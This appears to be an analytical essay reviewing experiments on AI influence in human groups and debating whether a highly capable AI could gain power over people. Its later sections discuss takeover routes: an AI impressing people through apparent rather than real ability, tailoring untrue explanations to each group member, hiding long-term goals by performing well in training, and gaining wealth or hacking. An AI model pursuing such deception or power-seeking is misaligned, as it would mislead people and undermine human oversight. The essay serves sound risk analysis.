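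So when people know how accurate an AI is, its influence on them depends largely on how well it actually performs. However, the advisers were only labels on a screen, and real users rarely get an exact accuracy figure.

Interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral choices, also suggest that an AI exerts less social pressure than people do. Participants who faced disagreement from other people described tension and anxiety. Some who faced an AI gave it little authority, and one said, "I am unquestionably superior to AI." When the AI explained its reasoning, participants treated it as a guide but felt the decision was still their own.

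### AI systems as teammates

An AI can affect a group without anyone noticing that it is there. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), Yan, Han and colleagues placed 905 people in teams of three for a ten-minute text discussion without telling them that some teammates were AI systems. One task was a survival ranking much like the shipwreck exercise.

Participants were poor at detecting the AI teammates. Supportive AI teammates improved the quality of the discussion, while those that kept disagreeing made it worse and made people feel less safe speaking up. Both effects occurred whether or not participants were good at spotting the AI. The effects came from the AI's manner, since the researchers had programmed some systems to encourage and others to object. The results don't show whose opinion the team adopted or whom it saw as leader.

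People feel less attached to a team when they know that a teammate is an AI. In *Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming*, 67 pairs worked together and then received a third teammate. Cohesion and identification with the team were lower when the newcomer was an AI than when it was a person. People's behaviour may depend less on whether a teammate is an AI. In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had three people and a bot play a game about contributing to a common fund. They concluded that cooperation depends on how members behave, not on who or what they are.

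*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team* (2025) describes an experiment in which a human expert posed as an AI. Teams of three that believed they had an AI partner performed worse than all-human teams. Over time, participants rated the supposed AI more highly for leadership, helpfulness and trust, although their teams' results remained poor. Believing the partner was an AI may not explain the poor results, because an expert pretending to be a machine may also behave differently from an ordinary teammate.

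### Groups with many AI members

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on who follows whom. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's descriptions and how similar they were. Over time, a group could settle on a common description. The researchers varied how many of the 24 members were AI systems.

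They measured how far each human moved towards the AI members' first descriptions, and how far each AI member moved towards the humans'. Their test statistics can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen human moved further than a randomly chosen AI member:

| AI members out of 24 | Similarity of descriptions at the end | Chance that the human moved further |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .70 | – |
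| 3 | .75 | 29% |
| 8 | .53 | 81% |
| 12 | .59 | 90% |
| 18 | .73 | 95% |

In groups with three AI members, the AI members mostly adapted to the humans, although a difference that size could be chance. With eight or more, the humans did most of the adapting. Human groups tended to describe the shape as something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit. In the group with 18 AI members, the common description listed triangles and squares.

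Chen and colleagues attribute the AI members' influence to consistency. It can't have come from being right, because no description of an abstract shape is correct. The AI members all ran on the same model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. A weaker model, which couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, had less influence, so ability mattered here, but only because it made the AI members consistent.

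With other factors held constant, people were nearly half a point less willing on a five-point scale to adopt a description if they thought their partner was an AI. This preference reversed in the group with 18 AI members. Compared with people in the group with three AI members, people there agreed less with the group's final description and were somewhat more likely to say that the AI had led. They seem to have followed the majority without thinking that it deserved to lead.

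These results need to be replicated. The sample sizes in the statistical tests imply that there was only one group for each number of AI members, and the group with 18 AI members contained just six people. It's therefore impossible to tell how much of the difference between the rows is due to the AI members and how much to the particular people who took part.

### Authority that a group gives

In most experiments where an AI has a leading role, the researchers gave it that role. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a 2026 review, explains that holding such a role is little evidence of acceptance, because employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice without accepting its right to tell them what to do.

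An appointed AI can help a group make better decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose whom to hire. Each member had only part of the information, so the group had to pool it to find the best candidate. With an AI facilitator, the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 33% to 57%. The margin of error on that increase is nearly 20 points either way, but some improvement is likely. The facilitator knew neither the candidates' ratings nor the right answer, so it must have helped by improving the discussion. The result reflects the AI's actual performance, but the groups hadn't chosen the facilitator and it didn't decide for them.

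The teams of three in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) likewise did not choose their manager. They learned that an AI manager would evaluate them and select the best player. Such experiments can show what people think of an AI manager, but not whether they would have chosen one.

In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), people chose whether a human or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute money. According to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, people preferred the algorithm but were happier with the decisions when a human made them. Their preference can't have come from experience of better decisions, so it must have come from what they expected of an algorithm, such as fairness.

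Two other experimental designs involve choosing rules for a group. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI, Work & Governance* examines whether people would voluntarily join a group in which only an algorithm can punish members. In *Endogenous AI-tocracy*, members vote on whether an AI should score their behaviour. An algorithm that divides money or scores players is more like a referee than a leader, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone in a discussion.

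Researchers have tested people leading AI systems more thoroughly than AI systems leading people. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) found in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* that people who led groups of AI agents well also tended to improve the results of human teams they were randomly assigned to. AI systems can evidently stand in for human followers, but this doesn't show whether people would accept one as their leader. *AI is Here to Stay* argues that an AI system could lead people only if they accepted it, because followers grant leadership.

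No experiment described here lets a group choose between human members and an AI that has taken part in the same discussion, but *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable method. In that study, 187 groups of four people discussed a survival task, and each group elected one member to complete it for them. Everyone also did the task alone, so the researchers knew who would have been the best choice. When members could see one another's names and genders, the people they elected did about 15% worse than the best member. The gap was smaller when everyone had an animal alias, mainly because groups were less likely to pass over an able candidate. Language models took part only as simulated voters.

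Researchers could test whether people would give an AI authority by entering one as a fifth candidate and telling only half of the groups which member it was. They could then compare the votes with each candidate's own score and with how competent the others thought that candidate was. This would show whether the AI won support by being better at the task or by seeming better.

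## What the human findings imply for a capable AI's influence

Without an experiment of that kind, writers on AI risk have had to reason from what they know about people. One line of reasoning would put a limit on how much influence a very capable AI could gain:

1. Among people, scores on intelligence tests only weakly predict who becomes a leader.
2. A very capable AI's advantage over people would lie in its intelligence.
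3. So that advantage would bring it little influence over people.

This contradicts the assumption, common in arguments for catastrophic risk, that a system far more intelligent than people would end up controlling them.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman come closest to making the argument in print, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They observe that companies and societies don't make a point of choosing "the top individuals in intellectual capacity" as leaders. They expect AI's main advantage to be processing large amounts of information quickly, a skill that IQ scores roughly measure in people. They argue that if this skill were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, but they don't.

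Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that, judging by the evidence, cognitive ability doesn't look like "a large factor in success". People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high scores, isn't a major force in the world. Money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness also help people gain power, and an AI may have none of them. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that "the physicists are not running the world" and writes that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together.

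All of them make weaker claims than those in the three-step argument. Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to surpass people in many technical fields, Patel thinks an AI could seek power, and Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

### Why leaders don't have extreme scores

Barak and Edelman take their evidence from the Swedish military tests, using averages for men that Dal Bó and colleagues published:

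| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

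No group's average intelligence comes near three standard deviations above the mean, but by itself this rules out only a nearly perfect relationship between intelligence and success. Suppose one person in 1,000 reaches a top position, and whatever decides who does so follows a normal distribution. Those who succeed are on average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on it. Their average intelligence is 3.4 times its correlation with success, so a correlation of .25 puts them at about 0.85, the figure for chief executives of the largest companies. A correlation of .50 puts them at only 1.7, and an average of 3 would require a correlation of about .9. The Swedish averages are therefore consistent with the meta-analyses, which find a fairly weak relationship.

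Barak and Edelman also think it matters that doctors outscore chief executives, because they believe that decisions with distant consequences depend less on reasoning ability. A more ordinary explanation is that people have to pass exams to become doctors but not to run a company.

They find it implausible that companies would do better with more intelligent chief executives than they have, given how much companies pay. This assumes that boards can recognise the candidates who would lead best. The Essex experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since ability predicted how well randomly chosen managers did, while wanting the job did not. So the first premise is true about who becomes a leader, but it doesn't follow that intelligence is of little use to those who lead.

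Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract reasoning than with height. The Swedish data on chief executives suggest the opposite. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in his essay *Competent Elites*, where he describes being struck by how able the executives were at a closed conference where about half of the guests ran something. But he knew who they were when he judged them, and people tend to think leaders are clever. He also admits that organisers who would invite him were not a typical sample.

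### What "intelligence" means in the AI debate

The second premise is ambiguous. A Wonderlic score measures how well someone reasons about short, well-defined problems. Most people who worry about very intelligent AI are thinking of a much broader ability.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them as improving its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Social manipulation and strategising are much closer to what people usually mean by leadership skills than to anything Raven's matrices measure.

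Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the objection on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn't intelligence overrated?* accepts that nerds don't run the world. But they use "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice, which includes an orator's power to move a crowd as well as an engineer's skill. They point out that charisma "isn't a substance produced by your kidneys". *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* explains that they use the word as a label for capabilities, whatever processes inside a brain or machine produce them.

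On this definition, the three-step argument fails because its first premise is about test scores and its second is about a collection of abilities that includes persuading people. We can't infer anything about the whole collection from a correlation of .19 for one part of it.

But the wide definition can make the opposite conclusion trivially true. If intelligence includes every skill that wins influence, a more intelligent system could win more influence by definition. Patel argues that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Häggström (2021) discusses a related complaint by the philosophers Müller and Cannon. They hold that the standard argument for existential risk uses one notion of intelligence to claim that machines will surpass us and another to claim that an intelligent machine could have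 any goal.

A definition can't determine which abilities a real system will have. Patel points out that developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on particular valuable tasks, such as writing code, and he doubts that this makes them much better at gaining power. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" for an AI that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) examines this category. A savant that excelled at mathematics but not at dealing with people would fit the second premise fairly well.

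In 2022, Barak and Edelman were sceptical that an AI could gain much from social manipulation, since a person's large advantage in intelligence is little help in talking a dog out of a bone. Language models have since proved more persuasive than elite debaters in text conversations. The analogy doesn't fit those conversations well, because the people in them could follow an argument and a dog can't. Being persuasive is not the same as leading, but AI systems evidently don't lack social skill by nature.

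### Going beyond the human range

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI's advantage did consist of what the tests measure. It is tempting to take the human correlation and extend it. With a correlation of .25, the figure corrected for range restriction, each standard deviation of intelligence goes with a quarter of a standard deviation of leadership. Someone four standard deviations above the mean, with an IQ of 160, would have a predicted leadership rating of

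.25 × 4 = 1 standard deviation above the mean

About one person in six is rated that highly anyway. In a group of four, a person with an IQ of 160 would emerge as leader about 55% of the time if the other three were chosen at random, compared with 25% for a random member. This is a considerable advantage, but it falls far short of control over the group.

A person who fears AI could use the same formula to alarm people. If a system were 40 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, the formula would put its leadership 10 standard deviations above the mean, higher than that of anyone who has ever lived. Neither calculation is worth much, for several reasons.

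There is almost no data on leadership among people with very high intelligence. Only about one person in 31,600 scores at least four standard deviations above the mean. The 2004 meta-analysis covered 40,652 people, so if they were typical of the population, one or two of them scored that high. Any estimate of how intelligence relates to leadership at that level is a guess based on people with ordinary scores.

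Further up, IQ scores stop meaning anything, because they describe how a person ranks among other people. A score ten standard deviations above the mean would correspond to one person in about 10²³, far more people than have ever existed. Bostrom imagines learning that an AI has an IQ of 6,455. According to a blog summary, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies – Chapter 6* (2020), he thinks such an AI might answer test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else".

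A correlation also depends on how much everything else varies. At .25, intelligence accounts for about 6% of the variation in leadership, and other influences such as confidence, ambition, talkativeness and luck account for the remaining 94%. If the variance from those other influences were halved, the correlation would rise to about .34, even though intelligence had exactly the same effect. People with very high scores are also like everyone else in most respects, with one body, the usual legal rights and time for one conversation at a time. An AI would differ from people in all of these respects at once, and only some of the differences would help it.

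The relationship between intelligence and influence may also be nonlinear. In Simonton's theory, leaders lose influence once their intelligence is too far above the group's. But an ability that makes no difference at one level may allow something entirely new at a higher one.

Finally, a relationship among members of one species needn't hold between species. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees none. Nobody could work out what humans would be able to do to chimpanzees from whether the most intelligent chimpanzee in a troop leads it. In his essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributes both humanity's dominant position and its complex social organisation to its brains.

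Grace objects that this leaves out how people became powerful. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is better off because of knowledge others accumulated and because huge numbers of people now work together. On this view, an AI no smarter than a person would gain little from its own intelligence unless it could draw on human society. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be good at absorbing what people have written, though.

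*Superintelligence 8* also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who notes that a much larger increase in brain size among human ancestors brought no comparable gain in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. Grace similarly remarks that elephants don't rule gnats. These examples undermine any simple rule that the more intelligent species takes control. But the human case shows that a weak correlation within a species doesn't limit what a much larger difference can do.

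Grace doubts that people differ too little in intelligence for comparisons among them to be informative about AI, and she uses chess as her example. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart. With a gap that size, the Elo formula predicts that the weaker player would score about one point in 100,000 games. By the estimates she cites, an amateur is between 400 and 2,800 points above someone who moves at random, so the range among people is not small compared with the range below them. Computers played like amateurs in the 1950s and did not reach the level of a world champion until 1997. However, chess depends on a narrow set of skills, and there is no equivalent scale for leadership.

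*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that experience with the human range of intelligence may mislead powerful people especially. Politicians and billionaires know better than most how much power depends on titles, bank accounts and signatures, and how rarely anyone gets around them by being clever. They may therefore underestimate what a far more intelligent system could do. The essay acknowledges that its own readers, often self-taught outsiders, may make the opposite mistake.

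### If influence follows apparent ability

If people follow those who seem able, as the human findings suggest, there is also a risk that an AI system will gain more influence than its competence warrants by learning which signals impress them.

People who seem one standard deviation more intelligent are rated .60 standard deviations higher on leadership. For test scores the figure is .19, so the same difference in rating would take about 47 more IQ points. This comparison exaggerates the effect of seeming intelligent, because the .60 probably includes halo effects and cases where leading made a person look clever. Still, the experiment with fake résumés showed that changing only apparent ability can greatly affect whom people would choose.

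An AI system may be better placed to exploit this than a person is. When Murphy asked students to appear intelligent, they deliberately used only one of the methods that worked. Developers can fine-tune a language model with human feedback, which means adjusting it towards replies that people rate highly. If raters can't check an answer, they will reward one that only looks right as much as one that is right. The system can therefore become better at impressing people without anyone intending it.

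Signs of ability in people may not indicate ability in a program. A person needs years of reading to acquire a wide vocabulary, so vocabulary is some evidence of ability. But a language model writes as well about subjects it gets wrong as about those it gets right.

Grace notices that people often gain more from displaying intelligence than from using it. Many people who become very successful through cognitive skill are writers, actors or comedians, who impress an audience with it. Scientists and engineers, who use their skill to make decisions, less often become rich and famous. She allows that this may only reflect which fields give large rewards to a few winners.

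Seeing mistakes can weaken the force of these signals, but this depends on how often people check. Suppose a system sounds as if it is right 90% of the time but is actually right 75% of the time. Of the users who check ten answers, about a quarter will find no more than one mistake and have no reason to lower their opinion. Of those who check fifty, fewer than 1% will find five mistakes or fewer. Checking therefore corrects people's impressions well for arithmetic, or for code that either runs or doesn't. It works badly for advice on hiring or strategy, where the answer may take years to emerge and people disagree about it even then. Research also suggests that overconfident people don't always lose their standing when they are exposed.

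A good record isn't proof of good intentions either. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that a system with hidden long-term goals would have a reason to do well in training, because poor results would lead the training process to change those goals. Checking such a system's answers would show its competence but not its goals.

People might also discount whatever an AI tells them. Grace calls AI systems "intrinsically untrustworthy" as employees, because we don't understand them well enough to know what they value, and she expects employers to prefer people where trust matters. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* argues similarly that voters may reasonably prefer a predictable candidate to a brilliant schemer. Such distrust would lower an AI's influence at any given level of apparent ability. But in the experiments so far, the discount has been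 modest, and sometimes absent when people knew how accurate the AI was. Grace herself imagines a future in which AI systems own nothing, can't vote and are distrusted everywhere, yet speak so movingly that people might voluntarily hand them power.

### Whether people could follow a much more intelligent system

Simonton's theory suggests another limit. In it, the influence of a leader far above the group depends almost entirely on whether people can understand him. Under Simonton's formula with rivals, a leader four standard deviations above the group scores nearly zero, because almost nobody is close enough to understand him. If everyone could understand him, the same formula would give him a score of almost 100, the maximum.

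Simonton doubted that simplifying the message would help, since no single version suits everyone in a group. But an AI can talk to each member separately, using technical terms with an engineer and an everyday comparison with someone else.

Barak and Edelman give another reason to think the limit is weaker than it looks. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so a complex system may be able to explain its reasoning to a much simpler one. Discovering quantum mechanics took several scientific revolutions, but universities now teach it to undergraduates whose brains are no better than those of the ancient Greeks.

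However, some good decisions have no short explanation. Suppose a chess program sacrifices its queen because it has found a winning answer to whatever the opponent does. If the opponent has about 30 possible replies each time, a person checking this would have to go through 27,000 lines of play (30 × 30 × 30) to cover the opponent's next three moves, and 729 million to cover the next six. Barak and Edelman imagine an "AI CEO" whose strategies are similarly hard to explain, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow it blindly. They find an "AI adviser" more plausible. It would recommend a step, such as selling at a loss to gain market share, and explain it in terms the board can judge.

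A system that adapts its explanations therefore escapes the limit only when people can check a simplified version of its plan. If they would have to take the plan on trust, the system could still give them a simple explanation that wasn't the real one. Tailoring an explanation until a listener accepts it takes the same skill whether or not the explanation is true. When the system talks to group members separately, it is also harder for them to notice that they have heard different reasons, unless they compare what they were told.

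### Influence without being chosen as leader

The leadership data all concern influence that other people grant. A capable AI could affect events without anyone regarding it as a leader, and neither the .19 nor the .60 can be used to estimate the size of that effect.

A capable AI could gain influence through the work people give it. If a company has an AI sort 1,000 job applications and interviews only the 20 it recommends, the AI has decided the outcome for the other 980, though managers may think of it as office software. An AI adviser that drafts every option has similar influence even if people make all the final decisions, for the same reason that talkative members of a group get more of their ideas adopted.

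Real ability should matter more to an AI's influence than it does in a discussion among strangers. Barak and Edelman distinguish work that others can judge as it stands, such as software or a bridge design, from long-term strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until the results are known. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage in the first kind of work and hardly any in the second, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans to succeed. On this view, an "AI engineer" would be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

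Doing the work doesn't necessarily bring power, though. NASA employed people as "computers" until the 1960s, and a $10 calculator now outperforms all of them but has no influence over space policy. Grace points out that the income from an AI's work would probably go to its owners. An AI with its own aims might still use its work to gain some influence, for instance by writing advertisements that sell the goods and also slightly further those aims.

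Money can buy cooperation from people who have no opinion of the buyer's intelligence. Grace questions whether a more intelligent party would overtake one that starts with more resources. The answer depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose an AI could own property and began with 1% of all wealth. If its wealth grew by 10% a year and everyone else's by 5%, it would take about 99 years to own half, which would give people generations to respond. If its wealth grew by 50% a year instead, it would take about 13 years. Laws that prevented an AI from owning anything would stop this process, unless it acted through people who could own property.

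An AI might also act directly. Bostrom lists hacking and technology research because they could bring money, infrastructure or military force without anyone's consent. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* objects to the picture of "raw, purified intelligence" that dominates without constraint and manipulates people into doing its bidding. The objection is partly persuasive for plans that depend on people behaving as predicted, but breaking into a badly protected computer depends less on that.

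Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at hacking, but argue that the relevant opponents are people with AI tools of their own. Defenders could use these tools to write provably secure software, for example. Grace similarly argues that an AI system that would have made art much faster than an artist in 2015 might be barely faster than an artist using the image generators of 2022. Whether an AI could get far by acting directly therefore depends on how it compares with people using their tools, and on whether attack or defence gains more from the technology.

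Patel thinks that automated firms will most likely outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI outwitting everybody. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who wrote that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. The correlation between countries is hard to interpret, since rich countries can afford better schools and nutrition, which may raise test scores. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

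A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum draws a less comforting conclusion. Human organisations have to combine the physicist's knowledge with the politician's social instincts, which usually belong to different people. An AI might have both and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals. The group's capabilities would depend on how well the copies worked together, and a correlation between one person's test score and his standing among strangers doesn't measure that.
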